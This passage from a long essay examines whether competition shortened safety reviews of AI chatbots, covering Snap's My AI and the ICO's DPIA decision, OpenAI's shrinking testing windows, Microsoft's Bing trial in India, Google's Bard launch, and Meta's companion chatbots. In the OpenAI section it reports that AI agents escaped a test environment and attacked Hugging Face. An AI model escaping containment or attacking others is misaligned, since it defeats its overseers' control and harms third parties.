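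Snap also consulted the regulator late. In mid-March it asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after the general release. When ICO staff then asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May, received redacted copies of the earlier versions at the end of the month and got the full texts on 5 June. Snap's description was reasonable, since companies should keep updating a DPIA. But the law requires the assessment before processing starts, so Snap should have had a version fit to show by April.

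### Four short assessments and a long one

On 6 October 2023, the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, in which a regulator sets out what it provisionally intends to order and invites the company to reply. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the company had a DPIA that met the legal requirements. Snap produced the fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November, less than seven weeks later. The table compares that version with the four from February to May. The middle column gives the ICO's criticisms, many of them provisional.

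| Subject | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | No adequate account of how Snap used personal data for advertising, or how long it kept each kind | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with a message, with retention periods |
| Teenagers | Risks "compounded", but no measures specific to children in the versions completed before the two launches | A separate assessment against 15 principles for children's services, with specific measures |
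| Sensitive data | No clear description of what users might disclose, or whether advertising partners received it | A list that includes health, sexual orientation, religion and politics, with the consequences of a leak |
| Public concerns | No discussion of worries about generative AI | A discussion of those worries and of how new the technology was |
| Alternatives | None recorded | Safeguards that Snap considered and rejected, with reasons |

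In the fifth version, Snap traced the path of a message through the system. It listed the data sent to OpenAI, which included the personality the user had written for the bot and "Memories", short summaries of earlier conversations. Snap also recorded that it kept conversations, apart from voice notes, until the user deleted them or closed the account, and kept the accompanying technical data for 180 days. The ICO considered that Snap could not assess the risks properly without considering these retention periods. A reviewer who does not know that what a teenager confides is kept for years will underestimate the harm from a leak.

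The ICO had also provisionally faulted Snap for ignoring what people expect to happen to their location data. Snapchat's Ghost Mode setting hides a user's location from friends. Utah alleges that My AI still received the location of people who had turned Ghost Mode on, and that Snap explained this only on a support page that was hard to find. West Virginia makes a similar claim about children. A context review would cover what a 14-year-old thinks Ghost Mode does.

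Snap and Utah also describe the feature's default setting in opposite ways. In the fifth DPIA, Snap called My AI "off by default" because it collected data only when someone used the feature. Utah says it was automatically enabled for everyone, because it appeared at the top of every user's chat list. Utah's description is closer to what a user sees, though Snap's is accurate about data collection.

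The fifth version covered teenagers very differently from earlier versions. In it, Snap recognised that they might tell My AI too much, or rely on it for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. Its measures included telling the model whether a user was under 18, writing the opening notice so that teenagers could understand it, and letting parents see whether their child was using My AI. By February 2024, almost a year after the launch, parents could also switch it off.

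Snap had recognised from the beginning that people would tell the chatbot sensitive things but, according to the ICO's provisional findings, had not explored what might follow from that. The ICO cited Snap's own log of problems from spring 2023 as evidence that My AI was handling information about ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An internal update from that April called the product an "AI best friend", yet Snap concluded in the fifth DPIA that users were "likely if anything to be more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO declined to judge whether this was right.

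The first three versions also relied on a safeguard in the notice shown when someone first opened My AI, which told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved this instruction to a support page without recording why. It introduced a revised notice in December 2023, after the ICO had raised the matter.

The section on alternatives may be the best evidence that anyone at Snap had argued about the design, because it covers the safeguards the company rejected and why, not just the ones it adopted. An outsider could not tell from the first four versions whether anyone had suggested keeping under-18s out of the first release.

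Longer documents are not always better. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, Ruth Boardman, a privacy lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, remarks that companies completing such assessments on a large scale find it hard to avoid errors and one-word entries. Boardman also suggests that language models could help write the fuller explanations that the ICO prefers. If they do, regulators will be even less able to judge from a document's length how much thought went into it. Snap, however, also changed the product, adding a new notice for users and an off switch for parents.

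The fifth version also gives a rough idea of how long a proper assessment would have taken. Snap wrote it in under seven weeks, using the ICO's list of defects and several months of usage data. Before launch, Snap would have had to estimate the number of teenage users and find the defects itself. Still, the assessment would probably have delayed the launch by weeks or a few months, and Snap could have done some of the work while its engineers were building the feature.

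### The "high" risk to teenagers

In a DPIA, the company scores each risk twice. It first estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, which gives an overall rating. It then lists its safeguards and estimates the risk that remains, called the residual risk. If the residual risk is high, UK law requires the company to consult the ICO before it starts processing the data.

In each of the first four versions, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant", and the overall risk as "high". It also rated the residual risk "high" and marked it "accepted". Snap launched My AI without consulting the ICO, apparently accepting a high risk to children.

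Snap said that the entry was a mistake. According to the executive's witness statement, the February meetings had concluded that the company's safeguards dealt with every high risk, including those to children, for whom the remaining risk was medium. Someone recorded this wrongly in the first version, and the error passed into the next three "without anyone in the team noticing". The ICO accepted this explanation, although it found some inconsistency in what Snap had told it and observed that such an important error had survived four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

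There are reasons to believe Snap. The witness signed a statement of truth, and a company that meant to hide a high risk would probably not have recorded it four times. But Snap also had a strong motive to call the entry an error, because a correct entry would have meant that it had breached its duty to consult. According to Snap, participants in the meetings concluded that it had dealt with the risks to children, but the DPIA from the last day of those meetings listed no measures specific to those risks. General safeguards, such as the filter for forbidden terms, might have justified a medium rating, but the Washington Post's results, published 15 days after the launch, suggest that they did not.

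Even on Snap's account, the DPIA cannot have played much part in the decision to launch. Anyone using it to decide whether My AI was safe for teenagers would have seen the word "high" and asked about it. Nobody did in February, or in April when Snap was about to give the chatbot to everyone. Boardman suggests having software flag any assessment that records a high residual risk so that a person checks it.

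The ratings in the fifth version also call for some caution. Snap scored the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable material as probable and significant, and rated it high before safeguards and medium after them. It gave the risk from sensitive data the same two scores, but rated that risk medium both before and after safeguards. Perhaps "probable" there meant only that Snap would receive such data, not that harm would follow. A reader can question a rating only if the company has written down its reasoning.

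### What the ICO decided

In its decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO concluded that the fifth DPIA, as of 22 November 2023, met legal requirements and that Snap had not broken its duty to consult. Because Snap now had an adequate assessment, there were no grounds for ordering it to produce one.

The ICO made no final ruling on whether Snap had an adequate DPIA when it launched My AI. Its preliminary notice gave the provisional view that Snap did not, which the ICO neither confirmed nor withdrew. The ICO therefore did not find Snap in breach at launch or clear the launch. Boardman adds that penalties for past conduct, such as fines and reprimands, are a separate question from an order to put things right.

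The ICO still criticised the early versions in its final decision, calling their risk assessments "cursory" and contrasting their "single-word, unexplained conclusions" with the later reasoning. Its press release, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), was sterner. In it, Stephen Almond, the executive director who signed the decision, said the investigation "should act as a warning shot for industry".

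The ICO's assessment did not depend on how many days Snap had taken. The decision cites an earlier High Court judgment on a police force's DPIA, in which the judges required "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The length of a review does not determine whether it meets that standard. The ICO's decision provides strong evidence that Snap's paperwork was thin, but it cannot show that Snap had shortened its review, because the ICO did not compare My AI with Snap's earlier features.

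### American cases over My AI

The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), dated 16 January, disclosed that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's alleged "risks and harms" to young users. The agency had been checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, and said it now had reason to believe the company was breaking the law or about to do so. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC has to refer a case if a company has violated a settlement or the agency wants civil penalties.

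All three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral. Andrew Ferguson opposed it in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), arguing that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. Snap told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was "based on inaccuracies". The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered how Snap had tested the chatbot. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued.

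Utah's lawsuit of June 2025 bears more directly on the length of the review. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleges that Snap tested My AI "for an unusually short time". "Unusually" implies a comparison, presumably with Snap's normal practice or that of other companies. The ICO's decision makes no such comparison. The rest of the sentence is blacked out in the version of the complaint first made public.

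The state later revealed more of the text. According to the release in Utah Policy, its charge of a "reckless" launch came from senior engineering managers at Snap, who thought the testing was insufficient. Other employees had warned that My AI "hallucinates answers", meaning it makes things up, and "can be tricked into saying just about anything". TechBuzz News (2025) also reported these messages at the end of July, as did News From The States.

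If the quotations are accurate, they are the best evidence so far that people inside Snap thought the testing inadequate. Engineering managers are harder to dismiss than outside critics because they know what testing a product normally gets. But the state's summary does not date the messages, so a manager may have called the plan reckless in early February, when several more weeks of testing could have followed, or on the day before the launch, when there was no time for more.

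Snap has denied wrongdoing but said little about testing in its published replies. It told KPCW (2025), a Utah radio station, that it had "no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters". According to the Standard-Examiner (2025), Snap complained that the state was trying to get round a court ruling that had paused a Utah age verification law.

Utah's investigators also tested My AI themselves. It kept chatting with a user who claimed to be 12 and then 8, although Snapchat's minimum age is 13. One tester can find this kind of fault in a few minutes, so its persistence suggests that Snap either did not look for it or did not fix it.

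*AG Sues Snapchat, Promotes Shield Initiative* (Douglas, 2026), a report for West Virginia's public broadcaster, says the state sued Snap on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the state alleges that Snap gave My AI to everyone, including minors, after only a short period of testing. Most of the suit concerns other parts of Snapchat, and its examples of bad advice come from The Washington Post's tests in 2023, so it adds another accuser but little new evidence about the review. As far as is publicly known, no American court has ruled on how Snap tested My AI.

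### OpenAI: six months, a week, a few days

OpenAI is the company most often accused of cutting its testing time. In a 2023 post on its approach to safety, it wrote that after training GPT-4, released in March 2023, it spent more than six months making the model safer. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed its tests for the most serious dangers into one week. For o3, released in April 2025, testers had only days, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarises.

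The decline in review time looks steep, and some of the people involved thought it was dangerous. Windows Central quotes a source who said that OpenAI had planned the party for GPT-4o's launch "before knowing if it was safe to launch". "We basically failed at the process," the source added. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary of the Financial Times report, cites eight people familiar with the matter, who described less time, fewer resources and less thorough tests.

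OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the figures. It told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It said automated tests had made the review of o3 more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Whether testing time really fell from six months to a few days depends on what the figures count.

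| Model | Reported time | What the figure seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More than six months | All safety work between the end of training and release |
| GPT-4o | One week | One set of tests for the most serious dangers |
| o3 | Days | The time that some staff and outside groups had for their evaluations |

OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 includes the time it spent changing the model in response to what testers found. The figures for the later models seem to leave out that work, along with any tests by other teams. o3's review period would be much longer if it were counted from the first version shown to the public, which OpenAI presented in December 2024, almost four months before the release, when it invited outside researchers to apply to test the model. That count would also be flawed, because OpenAI kept changing the model during those months.

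A like-for-like comparison of testers' own accounts still points to shorter reviews. Windows Central reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, compared with days for o3. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced models, said it had "relatively little time" with o3 and that its tests were shorter than those of the earlier model o1, according to *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* on Tech Twisted, a small technology site. However, the Windows Central figures may describe the longest time any tester had with GPT-4 and the shortest any had with o3.

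Automation makes it harder to judge how thorough a review was from how long it took. In a hypothetical review, 20 testers who each hold 50 trial conversations a day would hold 120,000 in 120 working days, or about six months. Software could run that many overnight. Little is lost if the scripts cover the same situations as the human testers did. But if the humans came up with new lines of attack during testing, the scripts won't cover those, however many are run. Windows Central's source said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Nobody has said whether this was because the dangers were hard to find or because no one had yet run the right test. A test of a few days would be inadequate in itself only if the dangers were hard to find.

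Two of the complaints reported by The Decoder concern the depth of testing. The first is that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. In these tests, testers train a model further on specialised material to see how much it could help someone who wanted, say, to make a biological weapon. OpenAI replied that nobody requires such tests as standard and that it documents its methods openly. If this complaint is correct, OpenAI ran fewer kinds of test on its more capable models, which is a reduction in review regardless of how long the testing took.

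Critics also object that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions saved before the end of development, instead of the model it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A company should check such a claim by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version, because a small change in a model's tone can substantially affect its errors.

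All these figures concern model evaluation, not context review. However long OpenAI tested its models, Snap still needed to check how a chatbot built on them would answer a teenager.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable testing time for any model released in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The company had also paused some training after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up time for safety, but outsiders cannot infer from it how long anyone tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

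The number of days a review lasts may also no longer be a good measure of how much testing was done. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents produce more than three days' worth of research output for every day that its human researchers work. If agents do a similar share of the testing, the company may be able to do much more testing in a week in 2026 than in a week in 2024. It may also do much more development in that week, which gives testers more to check.

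### A Bing test in India

In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to approve such releases, but Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft went ahead without first getting its approval.

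A Microsoft spokesman denied this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company changed its account. It confirmed that Bing had run small trials that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Kokotajlo's evidence was hearsay, but Microsoft's correction makes the central point almost certain, because a company has no reason to invent such an admission. Much else is unknown, including how many people took part, whether they knew what they were using and what checks Microsoft's own reviewers had made. The lack of the board's approval does not prove that nobody reviewed the test. The incident is also weak evidence for a race set off by ChatGPT, because Microsoft may have started the Indian trials before OpenAI released ChatGPT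 at the end of November 2022.

The first denial was specific and came from an official spokesman, but it was wrong, which is a reason for caution about other companies' statements. The spokesman may not have known it was wrong. A company that runs many small experiments at once may have to search to find out which model answered which users, and a safety board that depends on the company to tell it about a test has the same difficulty.

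### Records that would settle the question

Much of the evidence about My AI probably exists already. Snap handed internal documents to Utah under a subpoena in February 2024, and the ICO asked for the documents listed as resources in the first four DPIAs. The most useful documents would be the test plan, the notes of the February meetings and the dated messages from the engineering managers. A court would also want the edit history of the "Quips", to see how much of the detailed assessment Snap's staff had written by 27 February.

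Even complete records for My AI would show only how long that one review took. To show that Snap shortened it, someone would have to compare it with the company's review of an equally risky feature from 2021 or 2022. If Utah's lawyers based the words "unusually short" on such a comparison, it is the most important evidence they could publish.

OpenAI's records would have to separate the different kinds of time. For each model, the company could publish the date it fixed the final version, when each group of testers started and finished, which version they used and how many hours they worked. It could also list the planned tests that were still incomplete when someone approved the launch. Incomplete tests would be hard to attribute to automation, since faster tools should leave fewer of them.

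For the Indian trials, a short log would be enough, listing the date of the first trial, the exact model version, the number of people who received its answers and the date Microsoft first told the board.

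## Was competition the cause? Google before and after ChatGPT

A company that weakened its reviews after November 2022 may have done so for reasons other than competition. Google is the best case for testing whether competition was the cause. It had a working chatbot about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, refused several times to release it to the public, and then launched one within four months of ChatGPT's release. However, ChatGPT's effect is hard to separate from everything else happening at Google that winter.

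### The chatbot Google held back

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started the chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind ChatGPT, joined him. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business, describes how the team asked to release Meena, at least in a limited form. According to Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who later welcomed OpenAI's pressure on Google, the company's leaders refused because Meena did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also failed to get a public demonstration. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters.

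In August 2022, Google began to offer a limited version of LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experiments. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired that year after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had also considered a release at its May conference. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told The Washington Post that Google had planned a full public release for the end of 2022. Lemoine was in dispute with Google, so his word alone is weak evidence. But if he was right, Google was already moving towards a launch when ChatGPT appeared.

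The official reason for holding the chatbot back was safety, but people close to the project also give other reasons. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade blames worries about publicity and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into racist remarks. Grant and Metz, who covered Google for The New York Times, pointed to advertising, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue. Someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement.

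Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's laboratory DeepMind, said Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing business. "It's not that they were cautious," he said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023. He has since told a podcast that many people at Google were sceptical of LaMDA and raised safety concerns, according to ITPro. The two explanations are compatible, though Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business and may have an interest in criticising a competitor.

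Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

These accounts affect the baseline for any before-and-after comparison. If Google held LaMDA back partly to protect its advertising and its image, the years before ChatGPT were not simply a period of careful review that competition then undermined. Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that the company had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She suggested that ChatGPT gave it one by threatening its main business. On her account, Google had never valued caution for its own sake, and competition made caution riskier for its business.

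### The code red and the Green Lane

Google's leaders still defended waiting in the days after ChatGPT's release. At a staff meeting in early December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). He added that the technology was not ready for a broad release.

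Google changed course within weeks. Grant and Metz reported in December that its management had declared a "code red" and was reassigning staff to develop and release AI products. Some came from Trust and Safety, the department that handles abuse and harmful content. They may have made the new products safer, but their reassignment also left fewer people in the department to review those products.

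Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives who review such projects. He told its research and safety executives that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for release. Jen Gennai, the head of Google's AI principles team, attended and, in a recording described by Communications Today, summed up Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

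In January 2023, The New York Times described a slide presentation of Google's new plans. Google proposed a "Green Lane", a fast track for approving AI products. It would also look for ways to let product teams carry out their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on Twitter that "'recalibrate' means 'increase' obviously", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

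The slides also set different standards for different products. For a planned demonstration of search with a chatbot, the priorities were accuracy, safety and keeping out misinformation. For other products, Google set a lower standard and would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output instead of preventing it, according to the copy of the article in Deccan Herald. The main risks the company listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, which are largely risks of being sued.

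This presentation is the strongest evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's reviews, because it dates from less than two months after ChatGPT's launch and records a plan to speed up approval and take more risk. It does not show that Google carried out the plan. Google has not published how many products used the Green Lane, how much time they saved or which checks they skipped.

Pichai disputed some of this in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. "I did not issue a code red," he said, though he allowed that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. He confirmed that he was asking teams to move with urgency. He described the Green Lane as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company and called its commitment to safety "unwavering". Large companies do have pointless delays, but they can remove them without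 changing how much risk they accept. Pichai didn't explain why the slides proposed to do both.

### The decision to launch Bard

Gennai called her team together in December. According to Insurance Journal, Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Some categories, such as child safety, still required a score of 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 99% might not be necessary and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

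Google has not said what these percentages measure. If they are pass rates on a test, a product that barely met the lower standard would fail 15 to 20 times as often as one that scored 99%. That would be a large concession, but a selective one, since Gennai did not suggest relaxing the standard for children. Her advice is more consistent with Google choosing which checks to loosen than with it having stopped caring. Even so, the value of a perfect score for child safety depends on the questions in the test.

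Google announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Google told The Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google thus acknowledged that outside events had affected its standard for release, though it cited excitement, not a rival.

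That month, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Most viewers probably had no part in the review, but given the message, it is hard to believe that the people in charge did not know about the complaints.

Two reviewers on Gennai's team wrote the risk evaluation that she reportedly overruled in March, and they recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down how severe the risks were. This is more serious than overruling the team openly, because senior leaders might not have known that the reviewers wanted to stop the release. By her account, those leaders made the decision to go ahead with a limited experimental launch.

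Gennai denied playing anything down, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. That explanation is consistent with the claim that she took out the recommendation, and gives a reason for doing so.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product labelled an "experiment". By Gennai's account, the label also took away the reviewers' say over the launch. It matters whether this rule was new. If Google had treated the experiments in AI Test Kitchen the same way, Gennai was following normal practice, but if the rule dates from December 2022, the company changed its procedure just when it wanted to launch quickly.

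Google did limit Bard's launch. In the company's 21 March announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote that people had to sign up, that access would begin in the United States and Britain, and that Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. Google also included a notice that Bard would not always get things right. Pichai said that Google had deliberately used one of its smaller models, which he compared to "a souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars.

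A smaller model may be less capable of some kinds of harm, but it is not necessarily more truthful, and staff complained most about false answers. The restraint was also brief. In the same interview, ten days after the launch, Pichai said that Google would soon move Bard to a more capable model.

### A former employee's account

About a year later, an anonymous former senior employee gave a much harsher account in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. The source says that some early results were worrying, so staff wanted to examine the data behind Bard, but they were refused because "we are losing to ChatGPT". The source also says that Google later moved Gennai's team into other departments, after which risk assessments focused less on harm to users and more on risk to the business.

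If that is true, it is the plainest statement of motive reported from inside Google. But it is one person's testimony, and the article doesn't name the person who refused. Google called the claims old and inaccurate. Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview, so the usual review steps did not apply, which the source crudely rejected. Much of the rest repeats 2023 newspaper reports, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

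The article presents these claims as an explanation for the failure of Gemini, Bard's successor, in February 2024, when its image generator showed a range of people where it clearly should not have. The explanation fits only in part. The source says that Google had stopped caring about fairness and bias, but Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, attributed the fault to tuning meant to ensure that Gemini showed a range of people. Somebody at Google had therefore cared about bias, but the company had apparently not tested the remedy enough, since Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before it switched the feature back on.

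### Other possible causes

Google laid off about 12,000 people in January 2023, and its responsible AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programs. These losses may have weakened later reviews, but they cannot explain the code red or Gennai's advice on fairness scores, which both came the previous December.

Slower growth is a better candidate, because it began earlier. By December 2022, Google's search revenue had grown only 4% in a year, and the company was growing more slowly than at any time since 2013, except for one period during the pandemic. Executives might have wanted a new product anyway. But Dean was still defending caution in early December, after months of slow growth.

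The conflict over the ethics team and the largely voluntary reviews both predate ChatGPT, so neither can explain a sudden change. The voluntary rules also matter less for Bard because it did get a review. The reviewers recommended stopping it, so its launch depended on who could set aside their advice.

Some people at Google believed that the product would improve only through use. Hsiao and Collins called feedback from more people "the next critical step" in improving Bard. Shazeer said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback to Character.AI, though engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, not whether it is good for them. Belief in feedback can explain a limited release, but Google had already acted on that belief with AI Test Kitchen, without a fast track or a new level of acceptable risk.

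ChatGPT may also have changed Google's view of what the public would accept. Pichai told Hard Fork that he was surprised by how well people received it, because Google had perhaps paid more attention to the ways such models go wrong. In October 2025, he recalled being excited because "the window had shifted", according to NDTV. A rival's launch can make a company afraid of falling behind, but it can also show that customers will tolerate an imperfect product. The second effect would reduce Google's reasons for caution even if it had no fear of losing customers. It would not make the product safer, since people can enjoy a chatbot without noticing its errors.

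### Rivals that hurried and rivals that waited

Google's history alone cannot show what the company would have done without a competitive threat, so other companies are a useful check. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues in a March 2023 email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that its lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks.

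Google's later success counts against his prediction. Bard arrived six weeks after the new Bing, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports that Gemini now has 900 million regular users. But executives act on what they believe at the time, so they can cut a review just as short even if they are wrong that weeks matter.

Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "the reason it was boring was because it was made safe". Blenderbot changed the subject, for instance, if someone asked about religion. LeCun had an interest in blaming safety for a product that few people liked. Still, Blenderbot shows that a large company would launch a chatbot without ChatGPT's example, and that a cautious chatbot could look like a failure once people could compare it with a less restricted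 one.

Apple took much longer. In June 2024, it announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on the information in a person's phone and carry out tasks in apps. It postponed the release in March 2025. Craig Federighi, its head of software, later said the first version had not worked reliably enough. His reason concerned quality, but quality and safety overlap in an assistant that can send messages, since a message to the wrong person can do harm.

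Apple's delay shows that a company with strong rivals can still refuse to ship a poor product, but it is weaker evidence that Apple put safety first. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, a newsletter article summarising a New York Times report, attributes the earlier failures of Siri and its competitors at Amazon and Google to technical limits and business misjudgements. Apple may have had nothing good enough to rush out in 2023.

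Apple also had less to lose than Google by waiting. It earns most of its money from devices, and people could use ChatGPT on an iPhone, whereas a chatbot that replaced search would hurt Google directly. Apple still felt some pressure, since it advertised the new Siri before it was ready. The comparison suggests that competition puts the most pressure on a company whose main business is under threat.

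### How much ChatGPT changed

The order of events makes it very likely that ChatGPT caused Google to hurry and to accept more faults. Dean was defending caution in early December, and by January the company had a code red, a fast track and a plan to take more risk. No other suggested cause changed at that time. The people involved also cited ChatGPT when they explained their actions, which coincidental timing would not explain.

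ChatGPT may not have brought the launch forward by much. In the October 2025 interview, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT, so if Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's release, the rival barely changed the date. He also said the chatbot still had many issues when ChatGPT came out and that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk. Google may therefore have launched at about the time it had intended, but with faults it would previously have fixed first.

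Nor do these events show that users were worse off, since nobody has shown how many people acted on Bard's bad answers.

A second case might help separate the effect of a rival from the peculiarities of one company. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman declared his own code red in December 2025 because of Gemini's progress. OpenAI's review records from the months before and after would show whether its standards changed as Google's had.

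Comparing the two versions of Google's March risk evaluation would show what Gennai changed, and the minutes of the senior leaders' meeting would show whether the leaders knew of the advice to block Bard. The most valuable document would be a plan for releasing LaMDA, dated before 30 November 2022, that gave the intended launch date and the fairness score LaMDA had to reach.

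## Would more time have prevented harm? Meta's companion chatbots

Reviewers who have not yet found a danger may need more time, but if they have found one and an executive has overruled them, they need the authority to stop the launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Google executives who approved Bard knew that reviewers wanted to block it, but internal messages reveal more about who knew what at Meta, which released its companion chatbots in early 2024. Most of the evidence suggests that Meta's safety staff had found the main dangers to teenagers by the release or soon afterwards.

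### What staff warned about

US Senator Edward Markey had warned Meta even earlier. In September 2023, he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely". He also asked whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users. In a second letter, Markey (2025) complained that Meta had ignored the question.

The internal messages emerged from a lawsuit that originally had little to do with chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers of Facebook and Instagram to children. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he won a dispute over including chatbot records, which Meta had objected were "entirely infeasible" to produce so close to the trial.

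Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages in the state's filing, which became public on 26 January 2026. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, did not think it "advisable or defensible" to have a product that would create romantic companions under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors".

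Zuckerberg seems to have accepted that point. In a February message, an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romantic chats with underage characters, and that companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex, and to frame its account around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

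In March, two employees discussed parental controls, which they said Zuckerberg had rejected. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Staff were also working on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 could use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, wrote in an email that the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He feared that teenagers could come to use the companions mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta wanted the products "to be known for" that.

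Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage chatbots for romance. The February message supports Stone on both points, but his reply did not address older teenagers or parental controls. In Engadget's report on the filing, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta pointed to controls it had announced in October 2025, 19 months after the employees' exchange.

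The filing cites no messages or memos written by Zuckerberg. His views come from a colleague who relayed them and from someone's summary of a meeting. The evidence on parental controls is even less direct, because it is one employee's report of what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. Still, the meeting summary suggests that he had considered a stricter proposal, so more time to write warnings would probably not have changed his decision.

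### What the chatbots did

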